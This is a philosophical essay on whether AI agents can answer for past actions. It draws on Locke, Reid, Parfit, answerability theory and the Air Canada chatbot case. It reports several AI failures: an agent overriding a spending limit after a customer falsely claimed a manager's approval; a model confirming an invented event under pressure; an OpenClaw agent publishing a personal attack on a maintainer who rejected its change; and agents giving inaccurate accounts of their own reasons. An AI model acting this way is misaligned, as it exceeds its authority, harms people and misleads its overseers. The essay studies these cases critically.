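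Now suppose the manager gives the same file to a rival company's model. The model can recount the steps of the refund in order, make the case for it, and concede that the limit should have taken priority. But it is not answerable for the refund, just as a historian who can argue both sides of Napoleon's invasion of Russia is not answerable for the invasion. Even a perfect log would help its reader reply without making that reader a proper target of the demand. On Friday, the shop's own agent has the same file. Whether it is also in the clerk's position depends on its relation to what happened on Monday, which a more detailed log would not change.

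Writers on AI sometimes merge the two ideas. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply Shoemaker's scheme to a child who helps an adult rob a bank. If the child thinks it is a game, others can still attribute the act to the child. If the child knows that the robbery is for money, but not what is wrong with stealing, the child is answerable. The adult who planned it is accountable. On this account, answerability depends on being able to cite the reasons for which one acted. Clatterbuck and colleagues judged the language models of 2024 to be "at most" answerable, and doubted that these models understood their reasons in the relevant way. Current models are far more capable and can cite reasons for almost anything, but their fluency is poor evidence that these are the reasons for which they acted, as the definition requires.

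### When the model changes between the act and the question

The clerk's case assumes that she is much the same person on Friday as on Monday. Ramsoomair asks what happens when a person has changed a great deal. She begins with Stanley "Tookie" Williams, a founder of the Crips street gang, whom California executed in 2005 for murders committed in 1979. In prison he had renounced the gang and written children's books. His supporters shouted that the state had killed an innocent man, by which they meant that the murderer no longer existed.

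Ramsoomair calls the whole set of a person's cares and evaluative judgments their evaluative profile, and distinguishes altering it from replacing it. Her examples are versions of Alex, the violent teenager of *A Clockwork Orange*. After a treatment that makes him sick at the thought of violence, Alex still wants what he always wanted and remains answerable for his crimes. He also remains answerable at the end of the novel, when he is growing bored with violence and starting to envy a married friend. Ramsoomair then imagines that brainwashing has wiped Alex's values and replaced them with a new set. This Alex could accurately explain how his crimes came about, but she concludes that he is no longer answerable for them because he could not refer to any reason that he now holds.

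Most change is partial, so she needs a way to say how much is too much. She borrows one from the philosopher Delia Graff's work on vague words such as "bald". Two scoops of coffee never contain exactly the same number of grains, yet they are the same for the purpose of making coffee. Likewise, people remain answerable for an act if they are "saliently similar" to their earlier selves, meaning similar enough in the respects that bear on the act. Losing his love of violence would therefore affect whether Alex is answerable, even though a complete change in his taste in music would not. There is no fixed threshold, and a serious crime calls for a more careful comparison than a forgotten birthday. Being ashamed of an old impulse does not end answerability either, since the person usually still feels some of its pull. On this account Williams probably remained answerable, although Ramsoomair adds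 that this would not by itself justify punishing him.

Suppose the provider replaces the agent's underlying model on Wednesday. By Ramsoomair's standard, the new version is saliently similar for the manager's purposes if it gives complaints and spending limits the same weight as before, no matter how many of its parameters have changed or how much better its French is. If the provider has trained it to treat every limit as absolute, the tendency that produced the refund may be gone, in which case the new version can only explain what its predecessor did. The operator could cause a similar change just by rewriting the agent's instructions. The manager can test whether the tendency remains by giving Friday's agent copies of Monday's request, with the payment system disconnected, and counting how often it tries to pay.

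As a result, the more thoroughly the provider corrects the fault, the less remains of the agent that could answer for it. Human reform seldom has this effect, because a reformed clerk usually still understands what tempted her. Her profile has been altered, not replaced. Retraining looks more like brainwashing, though Ramsoomair does not think the method itself matters. She would be inclined to still hold Alex answerable if brainwashers gave him back his old values.

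Salient similarity is also not enough to make an AI agent answerable, though it may be necessary. A second shop may run the same model under nearly identical instructions, and its agent will then be saliently similar to the one that approved the refund, even though it had nothing to do with that refund. Ramsoomair does not have to deal with such cases, because she starts from one human being with one history and sets aside most questions of identity. In her earlier thesis, *Transformation and Exoneration* (Ramsoomair 2019), she argues that reformed criminals can extend their answerability by making the past part of their own life story. Reading a log and saying "I approved this" does not show that an agent has done the same, because the second shop's agent would also say it if given that log. Something further has to connect Friday's session with Monday's.

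### Four tests for a reader of records

These arguments suggest four tests for whether someone who knows of an act only from records has answered for it. The tests are a working summary, and none of these philosophers proposes them as a definition.

1. **The record is accurate.** A demand to justify an act assumes that the act took place as described. Anscombe's example is a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that somebody has poisoned it. It makes sense to ask him why he is pumping, but not why he is poisoning the household. A reader without memory depends on the record for the right description.
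2. **The reasons given are those acted on.** Smith's demand is for the reasons that the person took to justify the act, and reasons that would merely have justified it do not meet that demand.
3. **The answerer is the one who acted.** Ramsoomair's salient similarity is part of this, but the agent in the second shop shows that it is not the whole.
4. **The answerer can defend, disown or revise those reasons.** Hubbs's thief manages this by admitting that he had no good reason. A recording of a confession could not.

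The third test bears mainly on whether the question is a fair one to put to this answerer. The others concern the reply.

In the refund case, the record of the payment is reliable because the harness wrote it. The evidence that the goods were broken is less certain, because it comes from the agent's notes, which may only repeat what the customer claimed.

Friday's reply is weakest on the agent's reasons. Suppose Monday could have gone in either of two ways. In the first, the agent read the complaint about broken goods and let it outweigh the limit. In the second, the customer's message also falsely claimed that a manager had already approved the refund, and the agent took this as permission. The log contains only tool calls and their results, so it is identical in both cases, and the agent wrote the same line in its notes. When it reads these records on Friday, it gives the same explanation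 in both cases, that the goods were broken and it gave the limit too little weight. Every event it recounts took place, but the explanation is wrong in the second case. It is right in the first, but the agent would have given it either way, so the manager can't tell from it why the agent made the refund. If she relies on it, she may tighten the rules on damaged goods and leave the shop exposed to anyone who claims to have a manager's approval.

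A fair objection is that people guess at their reasons too. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people often make moral judgments by quick intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards. She replies that a quick intuition can itself embody an evaluative judgment, so the person is still answerable for it. That seems right, but it doesn't make the person's explanation accurate. The manager can keep questioning a clerk who guesses wrongly about her reasons, because she is still the one who made the decision. But if only the file connects Friday's agent to Monday, there may be nobody left to question when the agent guesses wrongly. Friday's agent runs on the same model as Monday's, so its guesses could be better than a rival's. Experiments would have to establish whether models can report the reasons they acted on, even within the same session.

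Whether Friday's agent is the one that acted remains open. It is probably similar enough to Monday's, but so is any other fresh session.

The agent appears to do well on defending and disowning, since it can concede the error and promise to refer such cases in future. The manager could test this by raising the opposite objection, perhaps asking why it kept a loyal customer waiting while it checked the policy. An agent that gives way to every objection is not defending or revising anything. The agent's promise may also lapse when the session ends, unless something saves it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can set a human subordinate right in conversation, but that there is no guarantee that talking to an AI agent will change its underlying dispositions. An unchanged disposition need not rule out disowning, because by Hubbs's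 standard the mother in Shoemaker's example can disavow her care for her son while continuing to feel it. But the manager has less reason to value the agent's apology if its dispositions may not change.

### Answering without an inner deliberator

These requirements may be too strict. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) argues that answerability belongs to a social practice of asking for and giving explanations, and that a machine can have a place in that practice without deliberating as a person does. In his main example, a robot called NAO moderates a discussion in a nursing home and reveals things that a resident, Tom, had told others in confidence. If another resident had done this, Tom would be entitled to an explanation from her. Kropf sees no principled reason to deny him one from the robot, since the disclosure affects his interests in the same way.

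Kropf also does not think that the robot's lack of intentions excludes it. If a robot bumps into a nurse and the nurse bumps into a patient, who spills hot coffee, the patient may ask the nurse for an explanation even though the nurse did not mean to bump into anyone. Kropf points out that a care robot selects its actions by programmed priorities and learned patterns. He treats these as functional equivalents of reasons because they guide what the robot does and can form the content of an explanation. Tom may then accept the explanation and decide not to blame anyone, so the exchange serves some of the purposes that an answer serves between people. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) supports a similar conclusion by arguing that actual practices of holding people responsible reflect and cultivate only a modest kind of moral agency, which some robots are capable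 of.

Kropf is right that an account of answerability should not require an inner deliberator. Smith's account does not require conscious reflection, and neither do the four tests. Kropf's argument also gives the manager a good reason to ask the agent about the refund, since the reply may be informative. But the harm to Tom shows only that someone owes him an explanation. A burst boiler also affects tenants' interests, and they take their questions to the landlord. Kropf replies that questioning only the designers would neglect the robot's own contribution. However, the home could describe that contribution, and Baum and colleagues argue that whoever deploys an agent is answerable for what it does, regardless of fault.

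The greater difficulty is sincerity, which Kropf makes a condition of a good explanation. He allows that a robot's action does not reflect a judgment about reasons in Smith's sense, and that current systems can be sincere only minimally, when their output reliably reflects the processes that guided them. He adds that conscious deception can be ruled out, but an explanation can be false without deception, as when Friday's agent reads its notes and guesses. Minimal sincerity is therefore a technical version of the second test, and a robot does not pass it just by taking part in the practice. One of the replies Kropf imagines for NAO is "I didn't mean to make you angry." If the robot had no intentions towards Tom, the sentence is true, but it does not explain to him why the robot repeated what he had said in confidence.

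## Locke's memory criterion and agents that read about their past

The agent in the second shop has the same tendencies as the one that approved the refund, but the manager has no reason to question it about Monday. The difference between the two must be some tie to Monday's session. John Locke argued in the 1690s that consciousness of past acts provides this tie for people. If he was right, and if reading a log can do what memory does, then Friday's agent is the one that acted on Monday.

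### The person a court may punish

Locke's chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, which he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, distinguishes being the same man from being the same person. A man is a living human animal, and he stays the same man as long as the same life continues, even as the matter in his body changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. It does this through consciousness, so a person's identity reaches only as far back as their consciousness does. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the neighbours would still see the cobbler, but the person would be the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince had done.

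Locke calls "person" a forensic, or legal, term because we use it to assign actions and their merit to someone. He thinks punishing Socrates awake for what only Socrates asleep had thought would be as unjust as punishing one twin for the other's deeds. In his view, someone who has irretrievably forgotten an act is the same man who did it, but not the same person.

Courts nevertheless punish drunkards who remember nothing, and Locke defends this practice on grounds of evidence. The prosecution can prove the act, but the drunkard's "want of consciousness cannot be proved" because people can't reliably tell real forgetting from pretence. Locke expects that on Judgment Day no one will have to answer for what he knows nothing of, because God can tell the difference.

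This defence of human courts does not apply to AI agents. If the manager opens a fresh session without any records, she can check that the prompt contains nothing about Monday, and the refund did not change the model's weights. She can therefore prove that the session is not conscious of the refund, whereas a human court could not prove this about a defendant's act. By Locke's reasoning, that session should not have to answer for the refund. The only difficult case is an agent that has read the records.

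Developers have noticed the resemblance between Locke's theory and their own designs. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, which presents open-source memory software, describes the theory as one that "maps directly to current agent memory systems". But Locke reserves the word "person" for agents capable of a law, and of happiness and misery, because a person is concerned about what its past acts will bring. Menon concedes that no continuous experiencer exists between an agent's calls, and settles for consistency of behaviour:

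D(B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′)) < ε

B is the probability of each reply agent A might give to an input. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the later pattern of replies departs from the earlier one, and ε is a small threshold. The second shop's agent could easily pass this test.

### Remembering an act or owning it

Readers disagree about what Locke means by consciousness of a past act. Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), takes him to mean memory, since people have no other immediate knowledge of what they did. Other interpreters stress that Locke's person "owns and imputes to itself past actions", and think he means that people make a past act theirs by now accepting it as their own. The text gives some support to both readings. Locke writes of repeating the idea of an action with the same consciousness one first had of it, which sounds like memory.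 But he also says that people own past actions on the same ground as present ones, and owning a present action doesn't require memory.

The second reading is more promising for agents because a model that has read the log will readily say "I approved the refund." But an incident with an agent called Paul suggests that this kind of owning can depend on very little.

Paul was an always-on personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automated check-ins called heartbeats, it began to refer to Paul as someone else and told its user, in a Discord conversation, that it had no direct access to Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the harness. When a session started, the harness put a description of Paul into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation.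 When the session resumed, the harness kept the conversation but left out the description, so the assistant lost the persona but kept the memory of having been Paul.

Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with between one and fifteen heartbeats, supplying the description either on every turn or only on the first. None of the 20 sessions that kept the description went wrong, compared with 37 of the 40 that lost it. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely. Even without the description, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions where a lively human conversation had come just before. Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions.

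Sometimes a user's correction got a failed agent talking normally again. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", and only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents in a comparison group that had kept the description. Fraile Navarro adopted this scoring method after coders disagreed about the original, which gives almost the same contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. In a separate batch, ten agents without the description showed no outward sign of a change, but all identified themselves as Claude when asked.

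The experiments cover one model and one harness, and an agent that calls itself Claude is not exactly mistaken. But the record of Paul's conversations was in the context window throughout, and a setting in the operator's software largely determined whether the model treated it as its own past. If whether an agent did something depended on whether it treated the act as its own, an operator could clear the agent of responsibility by deleting a few paragraphs from the prompt.

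Locke saw a related danger, since he could find no reason why a mind might not represent another agent's act as its own. He trusted God's goodness to prevent this mistake wherever reward or punishment depended on it. To avoid the same mistake, an AI agent depends on people to manage its records carefully.

### Reid's officer and Butler's circle

Reid's best-known objection concerns a brave officer who was beaten at school as a boy for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captured an enemy standard, and he still remembered the beating. As an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. On Locke's account, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general is the same person as the boy. But the general has no consciousness of the beating, so on the same account he is not the same person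 as the boy.

Agents that summarise their records can reproduce this pattern. Suppose Wednesday's session reads Monday's notes and writes a digest of the week that omits the refund, and Friday's session reads only the digest. Friday's session then has access to Wednesday's work, and Wednesday's session had access to Monday's, but Friday's has no access to the refund. The usual repair, as *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* explains, is to base identity on a chain of overlapping memories, which connects the general to the boy although no single memory does. This has the sensible result that condensing the notes would not by itself excuse the shop's agent from answering for the refund. But a chain of files can branch, because any number of sessions can read Wednesday's digest and each becomes another end of the chain.

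The theologian Joseph Butler raised a more basic objection half a century before Reid, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He argued that someone who remembers doing something is already aware of having done it themselves, so consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal Identity", just as knowing something cannot make it true. He added that remembering or forgetting an action makes no difference to what happened. Reid agreed, and accused Locke of confusing a fact with the evidence for it.

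The line "I approved the refund because the goods arrived broken" has the same circularity. It is true of Friday's agent only if that agent is the one that approved the refund, and reading the line cannot make that true. Records can still serve as evidence, the role Reid gives to memory. The encyclopedia article *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* notes that memory, for him, provides first-personal evidence. People know that they attended their graduation because they remember being there, whereas a log gives the same evidence to everyone who opens it.

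Some philosophers doubt that circularity defeats Locke's memory criterion. David Wiggins's *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* recommends examining any claim that it does critically, because there is something attractive in the idea of a person as "a self-recorder so to say", essentially aware of its own progress through time. An AI agent only partly fits this description, since it does not write its own action log.

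### Quasi-memory and the right kind of cause

The standard response to Butler begins with Sydney Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*. (He is not the David Shoemaker who distinguishes answerability from accountability.) Sydney Shoemaker agrees with Locke that people have a special access to their own pasts, and introduces the notion of quasi-memory to describe it without a circle. Quasi-memory is like memory, except that the person who has it need not be the one who had the original experience. In Derek Parfit's version, someone quasi-remembers an experience under three conditions:

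1. They seem to remember having it.
2. Somebody did have it.
3. The apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way.

Since none of these conditions requires the two to be the same person, a theory can use quasi-memory to define personal identity without assuming it. John McDowell has argued that such accounts are still open to an objection like Butler's. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends them against McDowell by distinguishing two types of immunity to error through misidentification. An example of such immunity is a woman who remembers having toothache last week. She may be wrong about the day, but she does not normally wonder whether somebody else was in pain.

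The third condition rules out much of what people know about their own pasts. A clerk who approved a refund on Monday may recall it on Friday, or she may have forgotten it and read about it in her diary or heard about it from a colleague. Monday's events help to cause her belief in all three cases, though the diary and the colleague would have informed anyone else just as well. Philosophers have usually counted only the first case as memory, because in that case her experience left a trace in her that later produced the recollection.

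By this standard, a log does not give the agent a memory. Parfit also considered looser versions of his theory that accept any reliable cause, and these give more support to counting the log as memory. The payment produced an entry, the entry produced Friday's belief, and software makes fewer mistakes in storing and retrieving records than people do in remembering. But the first condition is still a problem, because quasi-memory presents an act from the inside, as something the subject seems to recall doing, whereas a log of tool calls gives only the outward steps. The agent's notes do mention a reason, but only as a written record, like a diary entry.

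An agent that relies on a log can also make a mistake that memory normally rules out. Friday's agent can be right that an agent approved the refund but wrong to think that it was the one that did, because it works out who "I" refers to from a label in the file or from the manager's use of "you". The log is therefore testimony, which may be excellent, but Friday's agent has to trust that the testimony is about itself. Giving the model the complete text of Monday's session would provide much more information, although only experiments can establish how much of the original reasoning this restores.

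### Three readers of Monday's log

Suppose the manager gives Monday's log to two new sessions of the shop's agent and to a rival company's model, then asks all three, "Why did you approve this?" All three reply in the first person.

Reading about the act cannot be enough. If it were, all three would have approved the refund. Locke might have accepted that result, since he held that one consciousness acting by turns in two bodies would be a single person, like one man in two suits of clothes. Reid thought it a strange consequence that "two or twenty" thinking beings could be one person. The result would also be useless to the manager. One session might defend the refund while the other admits that it was a mistake, and she would have to conclude that a single agent had done both, although neither session knew what the other had told her. An auditor's model would also become a party to every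 case it reviewed.

A small pilot study in *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) shows how poorly reading distinguishes one model from another. The paper uses pairs of invented characters who share a public profile but have different histories. In one pair, both characters are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana named Mara, with the same education and personality, but only one has lived in Kyoto. The test questions have different correct answers for the two, such as where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto.

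He and Yu prove that a model that knows only the profile must do badly on such questions. It receives the same input for all m histories, so its probability of giving any particular reply is the same for each history. If no reply is correct for more than one history, the model's probabilities of answering correctly for each history add up to at most 1. Its average accuracy is therefore at most 1/m, or one half when there are two histories.

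Their pilot used two pairs of characters and 22 questions, ten of which had answers that depended on the character's history. Given only the profile, both GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic scored 0 per cent on those ten, mostly because they gave neither character's answer. When He and Yu supplied the records, in six different ways, accuracy rose to between 87.5 and 100 per cent, and the two models had identical scores each way. Two pairs are too few to support general conclusions about the models, but the result is what one would expect if answering correctly about a past requires only access to its records. He and Yu say that passing the test does not establish a unique metaphysical identity. One error also suggests that a model can easily claim a past that never happened. Even with perfectly selected evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed under pressure that it had attended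 a genetics symposium that never took place.

Something other than reading must therefore single out the agent that acted, if anything does. There are four main candidates.

| Candidate | Who has it on Friday | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both fresh sessions, and every other customer's agent on the same model | The refund left no trace in them |
| Notes | Any system that the operator gives them to | The operator can copy them to the rival's model |
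| Role | Whichever system now handles the shop's refunds | The shop could give the rival's model the job |
| Causal descent | A continuation of Monday's own session | The operator can start two continuations |

Requiring the same weights excludes the rival's model, but two sessions can run on the same weights without sharing records. Their position is similar to another of Locke's examples, in which two consciousnesses share a body, one active by day and the other by night, with no access to each other's thoughts. Locke counts them as two persons. Role can identify who should deal with the complaint now, but that may not be who made the decision. A new head of department, for example, takes over complaints about her predecessor's decisions.

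The rival's model might not get the same content from the notes. Marya Schechtman holds that a memory's content depends partly on the wider psychology it belongs to, so some of it is lost when the memory moves into a different one. On that view, "serious complaint" might mean something different to a model that weighs complaints differently from the one that wrote it. Sven Bernecker, who replies to her in *Further thoughts on memory*, holds that content depends instead on a subject's relations with the physical and social environment. But even if the notes kept their full meaning and the rival's model understood the refund perfectly, it would still not be the model that approved it.

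Causal descent works better. If the operator had kept Monday's session open and the manager had asked her question there, the model would have had the same weights and the same working text that produced the refund, including the customer's message. Its answer would therefore have depended on much of what the decision depended on. None of the three readers has this connection to the decision.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, deny that causal history matters in this way. They describe a functional self as an organisation of self-attribution, autobiographical memory, beliefs about oneself, and goals that together guide what a system does. Stored records are not enough, because without self-attribution the other components are "only stored information", and a memory store that the agent never uses in its decisions does not preserve its self. Two systems count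 as the same functional self to the degree that they have similar contents playing similar roles, however each acquired them. An agent can keep its self when its memories move to a different model. On this account, both of the shop's sessions, and perhaps the rival's model, could have the same self as Monday's agent if they took over its memories and commitments and acted on them.

Yoshizawa and Kanai developed this account to ask which AI systems might have interests, and a system's present state may well be what matters for that question. But the account doesn't work for answerability. They accept that an agent given a fictional history holds those memories as its own, although the events never happened. A forged note could therefore give an agent a "past" in which it approved a refund that another agent had approved. Butler's remark applies here, since writing to a file now cannot change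 who acted on Monday. Yoshizawa and Kanai do not claim to settle identity in this stricter sense, and they allow that an agent's belief about being the same self can be false.

They also propose experiments that they have not yet run. One would keep an agent's memories and goals constant and change only whether a past event belonged to that agent or to another. If the agent's later decisions changed, "I approved the refund" would be affecting them in a way that "an agent approved the refund" does not. That would be evidence that agents can treat a past act as their own in what they decide as well as in what they say, but it would not show that they had actually done it.

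The remaining difficulty for causal descent is duplication. The operator could save Monday's session and reopen it twice, producing two continuations with an equal claim to be the original. Parfit held that when a person divides in this way, the two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original, but each can have what matters in survival. Similarly, it seems the manager could reasonably ask both continuations for the reasons behind the refund, because each has the same connection to the decision, but she could not reasonably recover the $4,800 twice. This difference between demanding reasons and demanding redress gives some support to those who distinguish answerability from accountability.

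In the original example, however, the harness discarded Monday's working context when the session ended. Friday's agent is more closely connected to the refund than the rival's model is, because it has the same weights and instructions and reads notes that an earlier session left for later ones. But it does not continue the session that made the decision. If the shop wants to question that session later, it has to save the full context before the harness discards it.

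## Whether operators answer instead of the agent, or alongside it

The agent that replies on Friday is only weakly connected to Monday's refund, but the manager is clearly the same person all week. She can also open the log whenever she likes, search it and act on what she finds, much as Otto does with his notebook. If the log can count as part of the agent's memory under the parity principle, it can apparently count as part of hers too.

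### The log as the operator's memory

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) use the term AI-extenders for AI devices that do part of a person's thinking. One example is a navigation app used by a taxi driver who always has it on, rarely questions it and could hardly find her way without it. They treat the driver and the app as a single autonomous unit, written A[E], meaning a person A extended by a device E. Unlike the app, a delivery robot is itself autonomous, so a person who works with one forms at most a collective, written A+E.

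By this standard, the log could be part of the manager even if the agent is not, because a log does nothing by itself. The agent is more like the delivery robot, since it approved the refund while she was busy elsewhere. She might therefore remember, in the extended sense, a refund she did not make.

Whether the agent or the manager has the better claim to the record depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | The agent | The manager | Closer to Otto |
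|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded log | Has the whole record in view in every session | Can open the record but rarely acts on it | The agent |
| Searchable memory | Wrote many of the notes, and uses them if it looks | Can read and edit the notes but seldom needs them | The agent, when it looks |
| Audit log | Never sees the record | Is its only reader, usually after something has gone wrong | The manager, if she consults it regularly |

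Even with an audit log, the manager's claim is weaker than it first appears. Otto rarely acts without his notebook, but many managers open a log only after a loss. A shop that checks every payment against the log each evening comes closer to meeting the constancy condition. The automatic endorsement condition is harder to meet, because a good auditor doesn't accept a record without checking it. The manager's account of the refund is worth having only if she checks the log carefully, but the more carefully she checks it, the less it counts as her memory.

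Telakivi and colleagues also show how a trusted record can make someone worse at answering. Their character Jari buys a device to improve his memory. At first it brings back forgotten incidents, but then it supplies vivid images of events that never happened. He bases moral decisions on them, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate properly. A manager who reads the agent's weekly summary instead of the log runs a similar risk. If the summary wrongly includes a supervisor's approval of the refund, she may defend an approval that nobody gave. They suggest that how to judge Jari depends on whether he chose the device and knew the risks. The manager chose to rely on summaries, so their errors would not excuse her.

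They also argue that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions. People tend to count a device as part of the agent when it helps someone act well, but as an obstacle to that person's agency when it does harm, even if both devices are connected to their users in the same way. Deciding whose memory the log belongs to would therefore not decide who has to answer for the refund.

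### Answering without being at fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver must still answer for the death. Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver owes the family an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care, though a short reply may be enough. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

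This departs from Smith and David Shoemaker, who tie answerability to a person's judgment. Kiener draws his argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, if he can't, make it up to them or apologise. Kiener says that for the lorry driver, the next best thing includes answering to the family. He presents this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

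The manager, the engineer and the model's provider could all meet Kiener's condition. The manager gave the agent its $500 limit only in words, the engineer connected it to the payment system without a cap, and the provider trained a model that sometimes disregards an instruction when it is given a sympathetic story. If the refund required all three actions, then each party contributed to it, and each had an obligation to guard against wrong payments. They are answerable even if each acted reasonably. The agent also helped to cause the loss, but it probably does not meet the condition, because an instruction in its prompt does not show that it had a moral obligation.

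A cause that never operated does not make anyone answerable for the outcome. Suppose the engineer had also installed a faulty backup program that would have paid the customer if the agent had refused. Since the agent did pay, the backup played no part, and installing it would not make the engineer answerable for the refund.

Kiener thinks the problem with harm done by AI is that too many people are responsible, whereas writers on the "responsibility gap" often worry that nobody is. Those affected cannot question everyone responsible, and it would be unfair to pick a few arbitrarily. An earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener, 2022), suggests a solution. It argues that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as a promise creates an obligation. They can do so before or after the harm, but only if they were involved in developing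 or using the system. A stranger's declaration would mean little to the victims and might insult them.

An employer can also make this a condition of a job, so the shop's owner could appoint a manager who agrees to answer for the agent's refunds. That agreement would not make her blameworthy for them. Kiener rejects a proposal that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do, because blame requires fault and nobody can create fault by declaring it.

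A manager who takes on this role needs the shop to keep a dated record of its own settings and decisions, in addition to the action log. The log shows what the agent did, but the owner may also want to know who chose to put the limit in the prompt and why the payment system had no cap.

### Answers for the people affected

*Making Systems Answer*, a project at the University of Edinburgh, focuses on the people AI systems may harm. Its members include the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos, and researchers in law. According to the university, AI does not meet the conditions for being accountable, so the project aims to make organisations better at answering for what their systems do. The team wrote a handbook for practitioners and built a prototype AI tool that holds a dialogue with people, to help large organisations answer to their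 most vulnerable stakeholders. In *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023) connect this work with a shift in the literature from systems that explain themselves to answerability to the people those systems affect.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that the usual explanation of the responsibility gap, that nobody fully understands or controls what an AI system does, is a red herring. Evidence from cognitive science shows that people have much the same difficulty with their own behaviour. If they are right, the manager cannot avoid answering the owner's questions by pointing out that language models are opaque, because employers answer for human clerks, whose minds are opaque too.

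Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund to a customer whose goods arrived broken. A dialogue tool could immediately tell him the grounds for the refusal, record his objection and pass it to someone who can reverse the decision. The agent itself could do this. It would then carry the shop's answer, as a letter would, and the shop would not need to settle whether the agent has reasons of its own. But this is useful only if somebody at the shop reads what customers send.

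Some philosophers would give AI a larger share of responsibility. *Making Systems Answer* treats accountability as something present systems are not capable of, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can deserve blame. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. Unlike a company, though, the refund agent has no money to pay compensation and no officers who can speak for it later. Even if the agent were responsible, that alone would not release the shop from responsibility.

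### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot, rather than the airline, was answerable for what the chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

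In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

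The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's words, not an agent's payments, but it is still a clear example of an operator failing to pass responsibility to its software. It also shows that a tribunal can hold an operator responsible without knowing why its software went wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong advice, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The closest thing to an explanation had come earlier from an employee, who admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said that the airline had noted the problem. The tribunal could order compensation, but a customer who wanted to know what had gone wrong would have learned more from the employee.

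### Whether an explaining machine draws blame away

The public may accept the idea of a responsible chatbot even if a tribunal rejects it. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn that algorithms that explain their decisions afterwards may attract blame that belongs to people. They argue that blame depends partly on the reasons behind an act, so a system that offers reasons seems to have acted on them intentionally. Its developers can exploit this impression through "agency laundering", using the algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect decision.

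Explanations can also shift blame onto the person affected. If a bank's algorithm rejects a loan application and outputs the explanation that more collateral would have secured the loan, the refusal may look like the applicant's fault, though he had no control over the algorithm and may be unable to get the collateral.

This prediction is plausible, but Lima and colleagues did not test it. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Such studies show that people are willing to blame a machine, but not that an explanation makes them blame it more or blame its makers less.

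*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote a personal attack on him and published it on its blog. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several sites, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog and not to his own account.

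So the agent's version of events won support from readers who met it first. But the estimate of that support comes from Shambaugh, the target of the attack, and readers who sympathised with the agent's complaint were not necessarily excusing its operator, since they could hardly blame someone nobody could find. Anonymity probably protected the operator more than anything the agent wrote did. A detailed log would not have helped Shambaugh unless he knew who held it.

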